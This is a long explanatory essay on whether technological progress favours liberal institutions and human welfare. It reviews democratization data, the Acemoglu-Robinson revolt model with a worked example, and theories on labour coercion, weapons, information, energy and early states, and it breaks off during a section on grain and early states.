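# Does technological progress favour liberal institutions and human welfare?

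## The claim and the pattern it tries to explain

Since about 1800, most of the world has acquired railways, vaccines, electricity and computers, and much of it has also acquired elections, legal rights and open markets. Economists, historians and political scientists have long disagreed about whether these developments are connected and, if so, which caused which. Some argue that technological progress tends to favour free institutions and improve people's lives. Others see the coincidence as a feature of one unusual period that could end.

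*The fragile equilibrium of technology, liberty and power* (Tucker, 2024), an essay in the magazine Engelsberg Ideas, states the first answer compactly. Tucker, a former Bank of England official now at the Harvard Kennedy School, writes that technological change and liberalism reinforced each other for three centuries, at least in hindsight. In his account, new techniques raised output without concentrating power in a despot's hands, and wider civil and political rights did not slow growth, because stability and openness gave people a reason to invest. He finds the same idea in Adam Smith, who credited David Hume with noticing that commerce and manufactures gradually brought "order and good government" to people who had lived in servile dependence on their superiors.

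Resistance is central to Tucker's explanation. He means by it anything, active or passive, that lowers what a ruling group can expect to gain from ruling, after allowing for risk. Productive technology has on the whole given more people the capacity to resist. Aristotle observed that the advent of hoplites, infantry with large shields, extended political influence in Greek cities beyond those who could afford a horse. Much later, innovation created a merchant class, which pressed for rights that protected its interests and also encouraged further invention. When factories arrived, a single worker could hardly bargain with the owner, but workers acting together won group rights and used them to press for the vote, which gave millions of people a way to act jointly against a government they disliked. Tucker wrote this as a warning, because he fears that surveillance technology is now reversing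 the process.

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and a winner of the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, gives a version of the argument in which wages matter more than resistance. In an August 2026 conversation with Yascha Mounk, he said that firms after the Second World War could not make more cars or fridges without hiring more workers, and that unions and democratic governments stopped them from coercing or cheating those workers. Growth therefore had to raise wages. Acemoglu thinks liberal democracy depends on such shared prosperity more than a dictatorship does, because a dictator can survive long without popular support. In his account, institutions are also part of the cause, because the same factories might have paid much less without unions or elections.

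### Three claims in one

Liberal institutions are elected and limited government, individual rights under law, and markets open to free exchange. Goldstein and Salib (2026) define them in nearly the same way in *Liberalism Forever*, as market economies under democratic government, and count both elections and the separation of powers as democratic institutions. Human welfare is how well people's lives go, usually measured by health, length of life, income, and freedom from violence and coercion. The two ideas overlap a little, since liberal institutions are supposed to protect people from coercion, but health and income can be measured independently of a country's institutions.

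Welfare and liberal institutions do not always occur together. Singaporeans are rich and have one of the highest life expectancies in the world, but *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the annual survey of the V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg, classes Singapore as an electoral autocracy, a country that holds multiparty elections but lacks the freedoms that would make them fair. It classes Liberia, one of the poorest countries in the world, as an electoral democracy. Two countries cannot establish how welfare and institutions are related on average, but they show that evidence about welfare cannot stand in for evidence about institutions.

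Tucker's essay conflates three claims that could each be true without the others. His examples of hoplites, merchants and factory workers illustrate the bargaining claim, which is that technology makes rulers depend on ordinary people, who can then obtain rights. The strongest evidence against this claim would be a case where technology made workers or soldiers more valuable to rulers, who responded by restricting their freedom further and kept those restrictions in place for generations. Evidence that people regularly kept their rights long after rulers stopped needing those people would also weaken the claim, because something other than dependence would then be sustaining the rights.

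The competition claim is that technology helps liberal societies outgrow, outfight or outlast illiberal ones. It requires no bargain inside any country, because a liberal society might arise by luck and then spread its institutions by winning. Tucker relies on this idea when he mentions the common view that the rule of law is a precondition of enduring economic success. The claim fails if illiberal states can buy or copy the same technology and then grow as fast, win as often and last as long.

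The third claim, about welfare, is that technological progress makes people's lives better whatever their institutions. It would be fully met in a world where people were healthy and prosperous but could not vote. Long periods in which better techniques left people sicker, poorer or less free would count against it. Life expectancy has risen in both democracies and dictatorships, which supports the welfare claim but not the other two.

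### The long count

States are about five thousand years old, and for nearly all of that time kings, priests, emperors or small groups of nobles ruled them. Some Greek cities gave a substantial share of their free men a part in government for a century or two, but large states hardly ever did. *The rise of electoral democracy* (Herre, Ortiz-Ospina and Rodés-Guirao, 2026) reports that in the late eighteenth century only two of 76 countries, the United Kingdom and the United States, had both an elected parliament and an elected government. Few of their inhabitants could vote, and *200 years ago, everyone lacked democratic rights* (Our World in Data, 2021) classes both as electoral autocracies in 1800 and lists no democracies anywhere that year.

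The date when democracy began depends on the definition. Herre and colleagues use the Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy, a dataset that requires an elected government and parliament, universal voting rights, an opposition and competitive elections. New Zealand was the first country to meet these criteria, in 1893, when women gained the vote. Classifications based on V-Dem's data are less strict about early cases. Our World in Data, which extends those data further back in time, classifies Switzerland as a liberal democracy from 1849, although Swiss women could not vote until 1971.

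| | V-Dem data | Lexical Index |
|---|---|---|
| People in democracies, 1900 | about 55 million, in five countries | under 1 million, all in New Zealand |
| Highest number of democracies | 95, in 2016 | 130, in 2015 |
| Democracies in 2025 | 87 | 117 |
| Other countries in 2025 | 92 | 82 |
| Share of people in democracies, 2025 | 26% | about half |
| Source | Nord and colleagues; for 1900, Our World in Data | Herre and colleagues |

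Both measures show a steep rise over two centuries and a fall over the last ten years. The rise was uneven. On the Lexical Index, the number of democracies fell from twenty in the early 1930s to nine at the end of that decade, and democracies became a majority of countries only in the 1990s. This fits awkwardly with the three centuries in Tucker's claim. Markets and the rule of law may go back that far in parts of Europe, but elections with a broad franchise do not, so his claim covers economic and legal liberalism for much longer than it covers democracy.

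Using V-Dem data for the end of 2025, Nord and colleagues find 44 countries moving towards autocracy and 18 towards democracy. The number of liberal democracies, which combine elections with courts, legislatures and civil liberties that restrain the executive, has fallen from 45 in 2009 to 31, and the United States left that category in 2025. About 74% of people now live in autocracies, up from 50% in 2005. The level of democracy has fallen back to its 1995 level for the average country and its 1978 level for the average person.

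Twenty-one countries are so close to the dividing line that the true number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95. India's classification affects the number of people living in democracies more than all of theirs combined. Our World in Data reports that this number fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025, and India, which V-Dem's data classify as an autocracy from 2017, accounts for 1.4 billion of the loss. By the Lexical Index's count, about 4 billion people live in democracies today, most likely because it still includes India. The Lexical Index also shows a decline, with thirteen fewer democracies than at its peak, so the direction of the recent change does not depend on India, but the size of the change in population largely does.

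In a V-Dem series that weights countries by the size of their economies, Nord and colleagues find that democracy has fallen by more than 36% since 2000, to its lowest level in over fifty years. Part of the fall comes from China and other autocracies taking a larger share of world output, which is evidence against the competition claim that liberal societies outgrow their rivals. The measure has also fallen because large rich countries, above all the United States, have become less democratic, and that has nothing to do with who grows faster.

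Even so, the world had only 36 democracies in 1975, fewer than half the present number. Technology has advanced throughout both the rise in that number and the decline since. So more technology does not always mean more freedom, and anyone who defends a link between them has to say which technologies favour free institutions and under what conditions.

### Why the pattern is hard to interpret

Two hundred years is about 4% of the history of states. Democracy in ancient Athens lasted nearly as long and then disappeared, so a pattern that has held for two centuries may still be temporary. A longer record would not help much if everything in it rose together. Technology has advanced almost without interruption since 1800, and population, schooling and the size of cities have grown too. Anything else that rose over the same period will correlate with all four, and the correlation cannot show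 which of them mattered.

The world's 180 or so countries provide far fewer than 180 independent tests, because countries copy one another and react to the same events. Nord and colleagues count 73 countries in the process of becoming more democratic in 1992 and only 18 in 2012. Neither factories nor literacy changed nearly so fast. The Soviet bloc had collapsed shortly before 1992, and governments that had depended on it, or had modelled themselves on it, changed together.

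The third and most serious difficulty is that free institutions may produce technology, in which case the two would be correlated even if technology did nothing to promote freedom. Goldstein and Salib hold that the early industrial nations were liberal and that their institutions helped to produce industrialism, with property rights and freedom of contract making growth possible. They cite Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson, and also Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who received half of the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics. Mokyr asked why growth became continuous only in the last two centuries, when earlier inventions had so often led to stagnation. According to Nobel Prize Outreach's *Joel Mokyr* (2025), his answer was that inventors needed scientific explanations of why their devices worked, so that one innovation could lead to the next, and that society had to be open to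 new ideas and allow change. People who live by an old technique have reason to resist a new one, because it threatens their assets. MAS's *Nobel Prize in Economic Sciences 2025*, from a Palestinian research institute, attributes to Mokyr the view that institutions in the Industrial Revolution overcame such resistance by protecting both the innovators and those who stood to lose.

Researchers can't assign liberal laws to provinces at random and measure the results a century later. Sometimes, however, a war, a border or the date of a statute divides places for reasons unrelated to the outcome being studied, and researchers can treat the division as if it were random. This is called a natural experiment. *The Impact of Institutions on Innovation* (Donges, Meier and Silva, 2023) used the French occupation of parts of Germany after the Revolution of 1789. The occupiers dissolved the guilds, introduced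 the French civil code, abolished serfdom and reformed landholding. The study compared the number of valuable patents per head in each county around 1900 with how long the area had lived under these four reforms, as measured by an index that Acemoglu and Robinson had built with Davide Cantoni and Simon Johnson.

Counties with the longest occupation had more than twice as many patents per head as counties the French never occupied. In their VoxEU summary, the three economists argue that the occupied regions were not chosen for their inventive promise. Napoleon wanted a military buffer, and when the victors divided territory after his defeat, Prussia would have preferred prosperous Saxony to the Rhineland, which it regarded as the poorer prospect. Better courts might have led people to patent more without inventing more, so the economists also counted innovative products shown at the world's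 fairs of 1876 and 1893, and found the same effect.

This is decent evidence that causation can run from institutions to technology, though for only part of what "liberal" covers. The reforms, which a foreign army imposed, opened trades and land to newcomers but did not bring elected government. Some historians also doubt the wider line of research. Donges and colleagues cite a 2016 article by Michael Kopsidis and Daniel Bromley on the French Revolution and German industrialisation, subtitled "dubious models and doubtful causality". The result also does not rule out causation in the other direction. Tucker's merchants obtained rights because of one set of innovations, and those rights encouraged further innovation.

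The other common tool is the panel study, which follows many countries over many years. V-Dem's dataset, which covers 202 countries and territories from 1789 to 2025, suits this method. We cannot tell from a comparison of Norway and Chad in a single year whether income, religion, climate or colonial history explains the difference in their governments. A panel study compares each country with its own past, so whatever stays fixed in a country drops out. It can also subtract whatever happened to all countries in the same year. Researchers can then test whether democracy tended to increase in a country after its income had grown unusually fast. This removes the effects of climate, and of the end of the Cold War so far as it affected every country equally. The results can still be biased by a reforming government that builds railways and law courts in the same decade, or by a revolution that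 spreads only to the neighbours. And since both wealth and institutions change slowly, a method that discards the lasting differences between countries may discard much of the evidence too.

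## Theories of how technology could reward or punish free institutions

Statistics alone cannot settle whether technology promotes freedom, so it helps to know how it might do so and what evidence that would leave. Most of the theories bear on the bargaining claim, because they try to explain when rulers have to share power they would rather keep. Others concern competition between societies, and one, by the historian Ian Morris, concerns what people come to think is fair. The theories often imply different effects for the same invention.

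### Revolt, promises and the vote

Acemoglu and Robinson (2005), in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, ask why elites created most democracies when they usually lose from democratization. They imagine a society in which a rich minority governs a poor majority and everyone wants the highest income they can get after tax. The rich therefore prefer no redistribution. The poor want a good deal of it but not the maximum, because heavy taxes discourage work and investment and leave less to share.

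Where the poor cannot vote, they can still revolt on the rare occasions when they are organised enough. Acemoglu and Robinson, in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, point out that people have less to lose by revolting during a recession. In their book they add failed harvests, debt crises and wars to the list of such opportunities. They cite the sociologist Göran Therborn, who noticed that many countries became democratic just after a war, and they suggest that citizens serving in the army have unusual power until they are sent home.

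To avoid losing everything at such a moment, the rich can promise to share their income, use force, or give the poor the vote. They give up the least with a promise, since they stay in charge. But people do not believe a ruler's promise of future benefits when the ruler can break it once the threat has passed, which is known as the commitment problem.

Rulers have given protesters good reason to doubt their promises. In June 1381 rebellious English peasants entered London, and Richard II agreed to everything they asked for. After they went home, he revoked the pardons he had granted, claiming that promises made under threat had no force in law. Four centuries later, in what is now Colombia, between 15,000 and 20,000 people marched towards Bogotá to protest against new taxes and monopolies. The archbishop accepted all thirty-five of their demands, and they dispersed. Royal troops then arrived,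 and the government hanged four of the rebels and cancelled the agreement. Nicholas II of Russia conceded an elected assembly, the Duma, during the revolution of 1905, but he dissolved it twice within two years, and his government rewrote the electoral law to favour landowners.

The vote is harder to take back than a promise of redistribution. Once the poor can vote, they set taxes themselves and no longer depend on the goodwill of the rich. Organisations also form around elections and will fight to keep them. After Britain widened its franchise in 1867, both main parties built national networks of clubs and organisers, which would have been worthless without elections. Coups still happen, and Acemoglu and Robinson explain them by the same reasoning, because a majority that promises to tax the rich lightly cannot bind itself to that promise either.

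Some politicians saw their choice in roughly these terms. Earl Grey, the British prime minister, told Parliament in 1831 that the principle of his reform was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". His bill gave the vote to part of the middle class but few workers, which shows that an elite may be able to satisfy its most dangerous opponents and exclude the rest.

Rulers can instead hold power by force, as South Africa's white government did for decades. The cost of repression is the money and output they lose, and the risk they take, by doing so. The risk can be large, because soldiers may refuse to shoot. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu sent the army against demonstrators, and the army changed sides.

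### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how these choices fit together. Suppose average income is $10,000 and the richest 10% of people receive half of all income. Each of them has $50,000, and everyone else has $5,556. In the book's notation, the rich are a share δ = 0.10 of the population with a share θ = 0.50 of income. A tax at rate τ wastes τ²/2 of average income, so the waste is small at low rates but rises faster than the rate itself. A revolt destroys a share μ = 0.45 of output, and the poor divide the rest. The rich have a 50% chance of keeping a promise they make in an emergency.

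If the poor could set the tax, they would not choose 100%. Raising the rate by one percentage point costs a poor person about $56, and brings back $100 less the additional waste, which grows as the tax rises. The gain and the loss balance at

τ = (θ − δ)/(1 − δ) = 0.40/0.90 ≈ 44%.

At that rate the government can pay everyone, rich and poor alike, about $3,457 a year. The possible outcomes are then as follows.

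| | Income of a poor person | Income of a rich person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | $5,556 | $50,000 |
| Revolt | $6,111 | nothing |
| Promise of a 44% tax, kept half the time | $6,049 on average | $40,617 on average |
| The poor get the vote | $6,543 | $31,235 |

The poor would gain by revolting, because they would have $6,111 instead of $5,556. In the model, this is true whenever the share of income held by the rich (θ) is greater than the share that a revolt would destroy (μ). The best promise the rich can make is to set the tax that the poor would have chosen, but this is still worth $62 less to the poor than revolting. Having the vote is worth more to them than revolting, so they do not revolt if they get it.

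In this example, conceding the vote costs each rich person $18,765, or 37.5% of income. Acemoglu and Robinson also measure the cost of repression as the share of income that the rich lose, so the rich repress if that costs them less than 37.5% of their income and concede the vote if it costs more.

The result is sensitive to the numbers chosen. Promises would be enough to prevent revolt if the rich kept them 57% of the time, or if revolt destroyed 46% of output instead of 45%. If revolt destroyed only 40%, even people with the vote would do better by rebelling, and the rich would have to use force whatever it cost. Peaceful democratization happens only in a fairly narrow band between these cases. Since the value of μ isn't known for real revolts, the model is more useful for working out which changes push a country towards or away from democracy than for predicting what any particular country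 will do.

Assuming that the promise is kept half the time is also generous. Acemoglu's (2024) lecture slides, *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, work through a version in which the same situation recurs every year and the rich share their income only in years when the poor could revolt. In this version, 1 − β(1 − q) replaces the chance of one half, where q is the chance that revolt is possible in a given year and β is how much people value next year's income compared with this year's. If revolt is possible one year in twenty and β is 0.95, the promise is worth only about a tenth as much as a binding commitment. Acemoglu shows that if the poor threaten to punish a broken promise at their next opportunity, somewhat larger promises become believable, but the problem remains.

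In this model, democracy comes about when people hold power briefly and want to make it permanent. People who could revolt at any time would not need the vote, because the rich could never safely stop paying them. A technology that gave ordinary people constant bargaining power might therefore improve their welfare by raising their incomes, but leave rulers in place without elections.

### How technology changes the bargain

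Acemoglu and Robinson hold technology and the stock of capital constant and leave the effects of growth to later research, but technology still affects most of the numbers in the example. They argue that industrialists should be quicker than landowners to concede democracy. Governments can tax land more easily than machines or skills, so landowners have more to fear from democracy. Landowners also lose more when voters abolish forced labour, because it suits farming better than industry. Unrest, meanwhile, does more damage to factories than to land, because factories depend on cooperation at work and on trade.

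This argument works only if industry makes revolt more damaging as well as making wealth harder to tax. If, in the example, a tax wasted τ² of average income instead of τ²/2, the poor would choose a rate of only 22%, and the vote would cost the rich about 19% of their income, half as much as before. But the poor would get only $6,049 from having the vote, and would do better by rebelling. The vote would again prevent a revolt only if revolt also became slightly more destructive, at 46% of output.

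Inequality can also either help or hinder democracy. With the other numbers unchanged, the poor obtain the vote peacefully only when the rich have between about 49% and 58% of all income. Below that range, the poor either have no reason to revolt or will settle for promises. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this is one reason Singapore, where inequality was low, saw little pressure for democracy. Above that range, the vote cannot give the poor as much as revolt would. Greater inequality also makes democracy more expensive for the rich. When they have 57% of income, the vote costs them about 45% of it, and they will accept much costlier repression to avoid it. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why white South Africans and the landed elites of El Salvador resisted democracy for so long.

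In *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism*, Carles Boix (2023) argues that technology affects inequality by changing which kinds of workers employers need. The early factories split skilled crafts into simple tasks that almost anyone could do, and the share of skilled workers in American manufacturing fell from 39% in 1850 to 23% in 1910. Wages stayed low, profits rose, and the owners resisted a wide franchise. Electric motors and assembly lines then created a demand for people who could read instructions and repair machines. Wages rose across the board, incomes became more equal, and the rich had less to fear from voters. In Boix's account, information technology has since favoured the highly skilled and made much routine work redundant, which has widened income gaps again. He thinks the outcome also depends on the general level of wealth and on what governments do.

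If Boix is right, two waves of industrial invention a few decades apart had opposite effects on the workers' position, so "technology" is too broad a category for the bargaining claim.

There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on these models. They imply that more unequal democracies will redistribute more, but Acemoglu and Robinson cite the economist Roberto Perotti, who found in 1996 that more unequal countries did not have higher taxes and transfers as a share of output. They reply that cause and effect are hard to separate here, since Sweden, for example, is equal today partly because it has redistributed for seventy years. Their historical evidence also doesn't show how often the threat of unrest works, because it lists successes. Most countries that became democratic did so amid unrest, but plenty of unrest has not led to democracy.

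The political scientists Ben Ansell and David Samuels argue instead, in *Inequality and Democratization* (2014), that newly rich groups, such as merchants and manufacturers, demand a say in government because they fear that the ruler will seize their property. Fear of the poor matters much less in their view. This is closer to Tucker's story of the merchants than to Acemoglu and Robinson's account. If Ansell and Samuels are right, an invention would favour limited government if it created wealth outside the ruling circle, even if it did nothing for the poor majority.

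### Scarce workers

Evsey Domar, an economist who studied Russia, saw that being needed could be a disadvantage, whereas all these accounts assume it is an advantage. In *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970), he argued that a society can have any two of free land, free peasants, and landowners who do not work, but not all three.

Domar argued that landowners gain most from forced labour where workers are scarce. Suppose a family can grow crops worth $100 a year on unclaimed land. A landowner who wants to hire them has to offer $100, which leaves him nothing. If the law forbids them to leave, he can give them $60 and keep $40. In a crowded country, where landless families already compete for work at $60, he gains little from such a law. Domar had in mind Russia in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, when it acquired large areas of thinly settled land and its government bound the peasants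 to their lords.

Domar concluded that scarce labour gives rulers a motive to enslave workers, but that the outcome also depends on whether the government is willing and able to enforce the restrictions. He knew of a major exception in western Europe after the Black Death, where workers were scarce but serfdom did not return. If scarcity were enough on its own, the bargaining claim would be backwards, because making workers more valuable would give rulers more reason to enslave them.

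Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky explained in *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011) why a scarcity of workers can either increase or reduce coercion, depending on which of two effects is larger. The first is Domar's effect: when workers are few, what they produce sells for more, so an employer gains more by forcing extra work from them. The second is that scarcity improves workers' alternatives, such as a job in a town or with a rival lord. In the model, force reduces what an employer must pay for hard work, so it is most useful to an employer who demands a lot of effort. Workers with good alternatives are expensive to motivate, so the employer settles for less effort and saves less by using force.

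The effect of a new technology therefore depends as much on where it creates opportunities as on how valuable it makes labour. A machine that raises the price of a plantation's crop, in a region where the workers have nowhere else to go, gives the planter a reason to use more force, whereas a new industry in a town that will take in runaways gives him a reason to use less. The effect also depends on the kind of work. Stefano Fenoaltea, an economic historian, argued in 1984 that an overseer can force people to dig or haul, but that work requiring care responds better to rewards, because a resentful worker can spoil it without anyone noticing. By his argument, inventions that require careful work should weaken slavery even if they don't improve the slaves' chances of escape.

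Bargaining theories therefore need to specify more than dependence. Rulers have to need people who can refuse, leave or do the job badly.

### Cheap and costly weapons

In "You and the Atom Bomb" (October 1945), George Orwell proposed that despotism flourishes when the best weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He considered tanks, battleships and bombers inherently tyrannical, and muskets, rifles and longbows inherently democratic. He thought a simple weapon strengthens the weak as long as there is no effective counter to it.

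Orwell thought that the flintlock musket made the American and French revolutions possible, because it was effective and almost any country could make it. Rifles were more complicated but still cheap and easy to smuggle, so even small nations could resist an empire. He expected the atomic bomb to end this. Only two or three states would be able to afford it, none of them could conquer the others, and their own subjects would have no hope of overthrowing them. He called the resulting stalemate a "cold war".

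In the worked example, cheap weapons strengthen the poor by reducing what rebels lose in a revolt and increasing what rulers lose by repressing it. But the number of willing people a weapon needs may matter more than its price. A Greek trireme, or oared warship, was very expensive but needed about 170 rowers, and some Athenians of the time said the city's poor had political influence because they rowed the fleet. By the same standard, a cheap weapon that one person can use against a crowd would be bad for liberty. Rifles also strengthen whoever is best organised, including militias and warlords with no interest in anyone's rights. Orwell's theory is better at explaining when a government can be overthrown than what will replace it. Historians who have tested the link between mass armies and the right to vote have found that it depends on more than weapons.

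### Dispersed and cheap information

Other theories start from what rulers know. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that an economy depends largely on facts that only a few people know, such as that a ship is about to sail half empty or that a machine is standing idle. No central office can collect these facts in time to act on them. Prices convey part of this information. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why.

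Technology makes economies more complicated, which creates more such facts and should put planners at a growing disadvantage. But better communications and computers also make those facts easier to collect and process. Oskar Lange, a Polish socialist economist, wrote in the 1960s that the computer had made the market's method of calculation obsolete. Hayek answered that much of the relevant knowledge exists only as skill and judgement on the spot, so it cannot be sent to the centre until somebody has acted on it. In any case, he was defending markets, and an autocrat can get most of their benefit by letting prices move freely, without holding elections.

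Noah Smith, an economics writer, extended the argument to politics. He treats elections and free speech, like markets, as ways of gathering information, which give a society an advantage when information is hard to get. He suggests that open societies can lose this advantage when information is easy to get, and borrows a model from the economist Jack Hirshleifer to explain why. In the model, investors race to learn something that will soon become public anyway. The winner profits by trading first, but society gains nothing lasting from the race, so the effort is wasted. Smith suggests that people in open societies similarly waste their energy shouting one another down, while a state that controls speech avoids this waste. One of his examples is the advice to new members of the US House of Representatives to spend four hours a day raising money, most of it for campaign messages.

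Smith offered this as a conjecture he hoped someone would refute. In another post, *The Super-Scary Theory of the 21st Century*, he describes a related possibility, that social media makes protest so easy that only states with tight control of the internet remain stable. He stresses that he does not believe this theory, but adds that he does not fully disbelieve it either.

Henry Farrell, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, objects in *Dictators are plagued by information problems too* that China has wasteful contests of its own. Drawing on Jeremy Wallace's book *Seeking Truth and Hiding Facts*, he explains that China's leaders could not observe what thousands of local officials were doing, so they judged them by a few statistics, above all economic growth, and promoted those who scored well. The economy grew, but officials also falsified figures, suppressed complaints, fought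 other provinces over valuable commodities, and encouraged the building of unwanted housing, expecting to move to better posts before the debts fell due.

Farrell's evidence undermines Smith's assumption that closed societies avoid such contests, but not his claim that cheap information makes open societies waste more than they used to. Farrell acknowledges that the waste could still be much worse in the United States than in China, and he thinks nobody has done the comparative research needed to find out.

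### Selection between societies

Even if Hayek is right that free societies make better use of what people know, rulers may resist freedom because they prefer a larger share of a poorer country. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in its background paper for the economics prize awarded to Acemoglu, Robinson and Simon Johnson, attributes the survival of bad institutions to the commitment problem. Rulers cannot credibly promise reforms that would make everyone better off, because they could later break the promise.

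According to the competition claim, selection makes successful institutions common over time, even if no ruler ever wanted to give up power for its own sake. Societies whose institutions make them richer or stronger may conquer their neighbours, attract migrants and investment, or survive crises that destroy others. Frightened rulers elsewhere may copy their institutions.

Technology can reward or punish free institutions by changing what makes a society strong. Smith's post summarises the historian Paul Kennedy, who argued in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* that states which marshal economic resources well displace those which do not. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, the advantage lay with governments that could collect taxes efficiently to pay for armies, as Britain and France could, while Spain repeatedly went bankrupt. In the nineteenth century, the advantage passed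 to manufacturing countries. Germany and Japan were among the winners then, though neither was a liberal democracy, so competition that rewards industrial strength does not necessarily reward freedom.

Japan also shows that a rival can copy some parts of a successful society and leave out others. After 1868 its rulers, alarmed by Western navies, introduced railways, conscription, mass schooling and new legal codes. They adopted a constitution in 1889 but did not give all adult men the vote until 1925, and parliament never gained firm control of the armed forces. Selection favours elections only if they help a country succeed in a way that an autocracy cannot match by importing machines, engineers and commercial law.

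Selection among states is also slow, and it has few cases to act on. There are fewer than two hundred states, and most have lasted through long periods of bad government. Conquest used to remove the weakest, but Tanisha Fazal found in *State Death* (2007) that it has very rarely eliminated a state since 1945. Selection now works mainly through imitation, which depends on what rulers believe made other countries succeed. They can be wrong for decades, as many governments were about Soviet planning.

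### Energy and values

Ian Morris, a historian and archaeologist at Stanford, argues that moral beliefs undergo selection. In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015) he claims that the amount of energy people capture limits which kinds of society work, and that the kind of society determines which values succeed. Foragers obtain well under 10,000 kilocalories per person per day, counting fuel as well as food. The most advanced farming empires reached about 30,000, and rich industrial countries use more than 200,000.

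Foragers live in small mobile bands with few possessions. They tend to disapprove of anyone who tries to dominate, though they tolerate a good deal of violence. Farming societies needed to organise large numbers of people to plough, store, build and defend, and those that accepted kings, lords and the authority of men over women did better than those that did not. Factories and offices work best with educated people who can move between jobs and buy what others make, so industrial societies that excluded women or kept serfs fell behind. Morris concludes that people in each age come to hold the ideas that suit their way of life. On this view, most people in 1300 sincerely thought hierarchy was right because it was useful for the way they lived, not because a lord had tricked or forced them.

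Bargaining does not explain why industrial countries have extended rights to groups who could not have threatened a revolt, such as children and people with severe disabilities. The general change in values that this theory proposes would help to explain it. The theory also covers a much longer period than the others. But it rests on only a few broad comparisons between three types of society, and a foraging band differs from a modern city in many ways besides energy.

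Morris printed his critics' replies in the same volume. Richard Seaford, a scholar of ancient Greece, objected to the idea that an age has needs, because rulers and peasants need different things and a belief in hierarchy serves the rulers. This is hard to check because very few peasants left a record of what they thought. Christine Korsgaard, a philosopher at Harvard, argued that people who hold a value think it is correct, and could hardly go on holding it if they believed it merely suited their source of energy. She distinguished the values people happen to hold from those they ought to hold, and suggested that the social pressures Morris describes may distort moral judgement instead of producing it.

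Some societies also fit Morris's theory poorly. Classical Athens was a farming society that gave poor male citizens a vote, although Morris treats small trading cities as partial exceptions to his rule. Qatar is harder to explain. It uses more energy per person than almost any other country, yet its hereditary ruler has very few limits on his power. Morris could answer that Qatar burns fossil fuel without depending on an industrial workforce of its own citizens. That answer is reasonable, but it makes the organisation of work the cause and energy only a rough guide to it, which brings his theory much closer to the bargaining claim.

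### What a technology would have to do

The same invention can help free institutions according to one theory and harm them according to another. A railway makes it easier for a serf to run away, but it also lets his lord sell grain in distant cities, which gives the lord more reason to keep him. It can carry newspapers and strike organisers, as well as troops sent to put down strikes. The table shows what a technology would have to do, under each theory, to help or harm free institutions.

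| Theory | Helps free institutions if it... | Harms them if it... |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of revolt | gives the poor occasional power to revolt, makes repression costly, and reduces what the rich lose by conceding the vote | makes repression cheap, or makes the rich so much richer that they would fight to avoid a vote |
| New wealth | creates fortunes outside the ruling circle, whose owners want protection from the state | puts new wealth directly in the ruler's hands |
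| Labour coercion | gives workers somewhere better to go, or requires careful work that force cannot extract | raises the value of work that people can be forced to do and cannot escape |
| Weapons | makes the best weapons cheap, or dependent on many willing people | makes them costly, or usable by a few against many |
| Dispersed knowledge | adds to the local knowledge that no central office can collect | lets the centre collect and use that knowledge |
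| Cheap information | makes expensive information easier to gather | makes information so cheap that open societies waste their effort competing over it |
| Selection between societies | gives free societies an advantage that others cannot copy without becoming free | works equally well, or better, under autocracy |
| Energy and values | supports a way of life in which treating people as equals is useful | supports one in which hierarchy is useful |

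## Farming technology, early states and forced labour

Until the last two centuries, nearly everyone who lived in a state farmed. The technologies that mattered most to rulers were those for growing food, measuring it and making people hand it over. These technologies have a worse record on freedom than the factory, though researchers disagree about how much the technology is to blame.

### Councils, soil maps and writing

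Small societies often governed themselves by consent. *The Decline and Rise of Democracy* (Stasavage, 2020) calls this early democracy, in which a ruler governs with a council or assembly he does not control. The Huron of North America had local and central councils in which women took part, and Hernán Cortés thought the government of Tlaxcala, in Mexico, resembled that of Venice. A review for the Cato Institute reports that councils governed locally in more than half of a sample of 186 societies that anthropologists have studied.

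Stasavage, a political scientist, attributes this mainly to what rulers did not know. A ruler who cannot tell how much his people grow may tax too little and lose revenue, or tax too much and drive them to revolt or leave. He can ask people who do know, but they will expect a say in return. Or he can send officials to find out, if he has any who can write, measure fields and judge soil.

China had such officials. By the end of the fourteenth century they were drawing "fish scale" maps, which recorded the soil of each small plot, and setting taxes to match. Aztec registers had signs for different soils, and Sumerian surveyors solved quadratic equations to help map fields. The Domesday Book, William the Conqueror's survey of England, barely mentions soil, and Europeans did not make soil maps until the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The late Roman Empire had about 30,000 officials, a quarter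 as many as Han China, and most of that organisation collapsed with the empire in the west. In Stasavage's account, medieval European kings called assemblies because they knew too little to tax without them.

He tested part of this on the same 186 societies, known as the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample. Societies with writing were just as likely to have councils as those without it, so writing had no direct effect. He did find signs of an indirect effect that fits his theory. Councils were more common where the land's yields were more uneven, and so harder for a ruler to guess, but only among societies without writing. However, Opie and Atkinson (2025), in *State formation across cultures and the role of grain*, count only 38 societies in this sample with writing, and a real correlation can easily fail to appear in so small a group.

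The comparison of China, the Middle East and Europe is more persuasive, though these are only three cases and they differ in many ways besides record-keeping. Stasavage accepts that officials can work alongside a council. He thinks it matters which comes first, because people who already have an assembly can help build the bureaucracy, while a ruler who inherits a bureaucracy has little reason to summon an assembly.

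### Crops a tax collector can take

Officials also need something they can collect. James Scott, a political scientist and anthropologist, pointed out in *Against the Grain* (2017) that nearly all the earliest states depended on grain, and that there is no record of a state that depended on cassava or yams. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), he concluded that intensive grain farming suited the states that oppressed farmers better than it suited the farmers.

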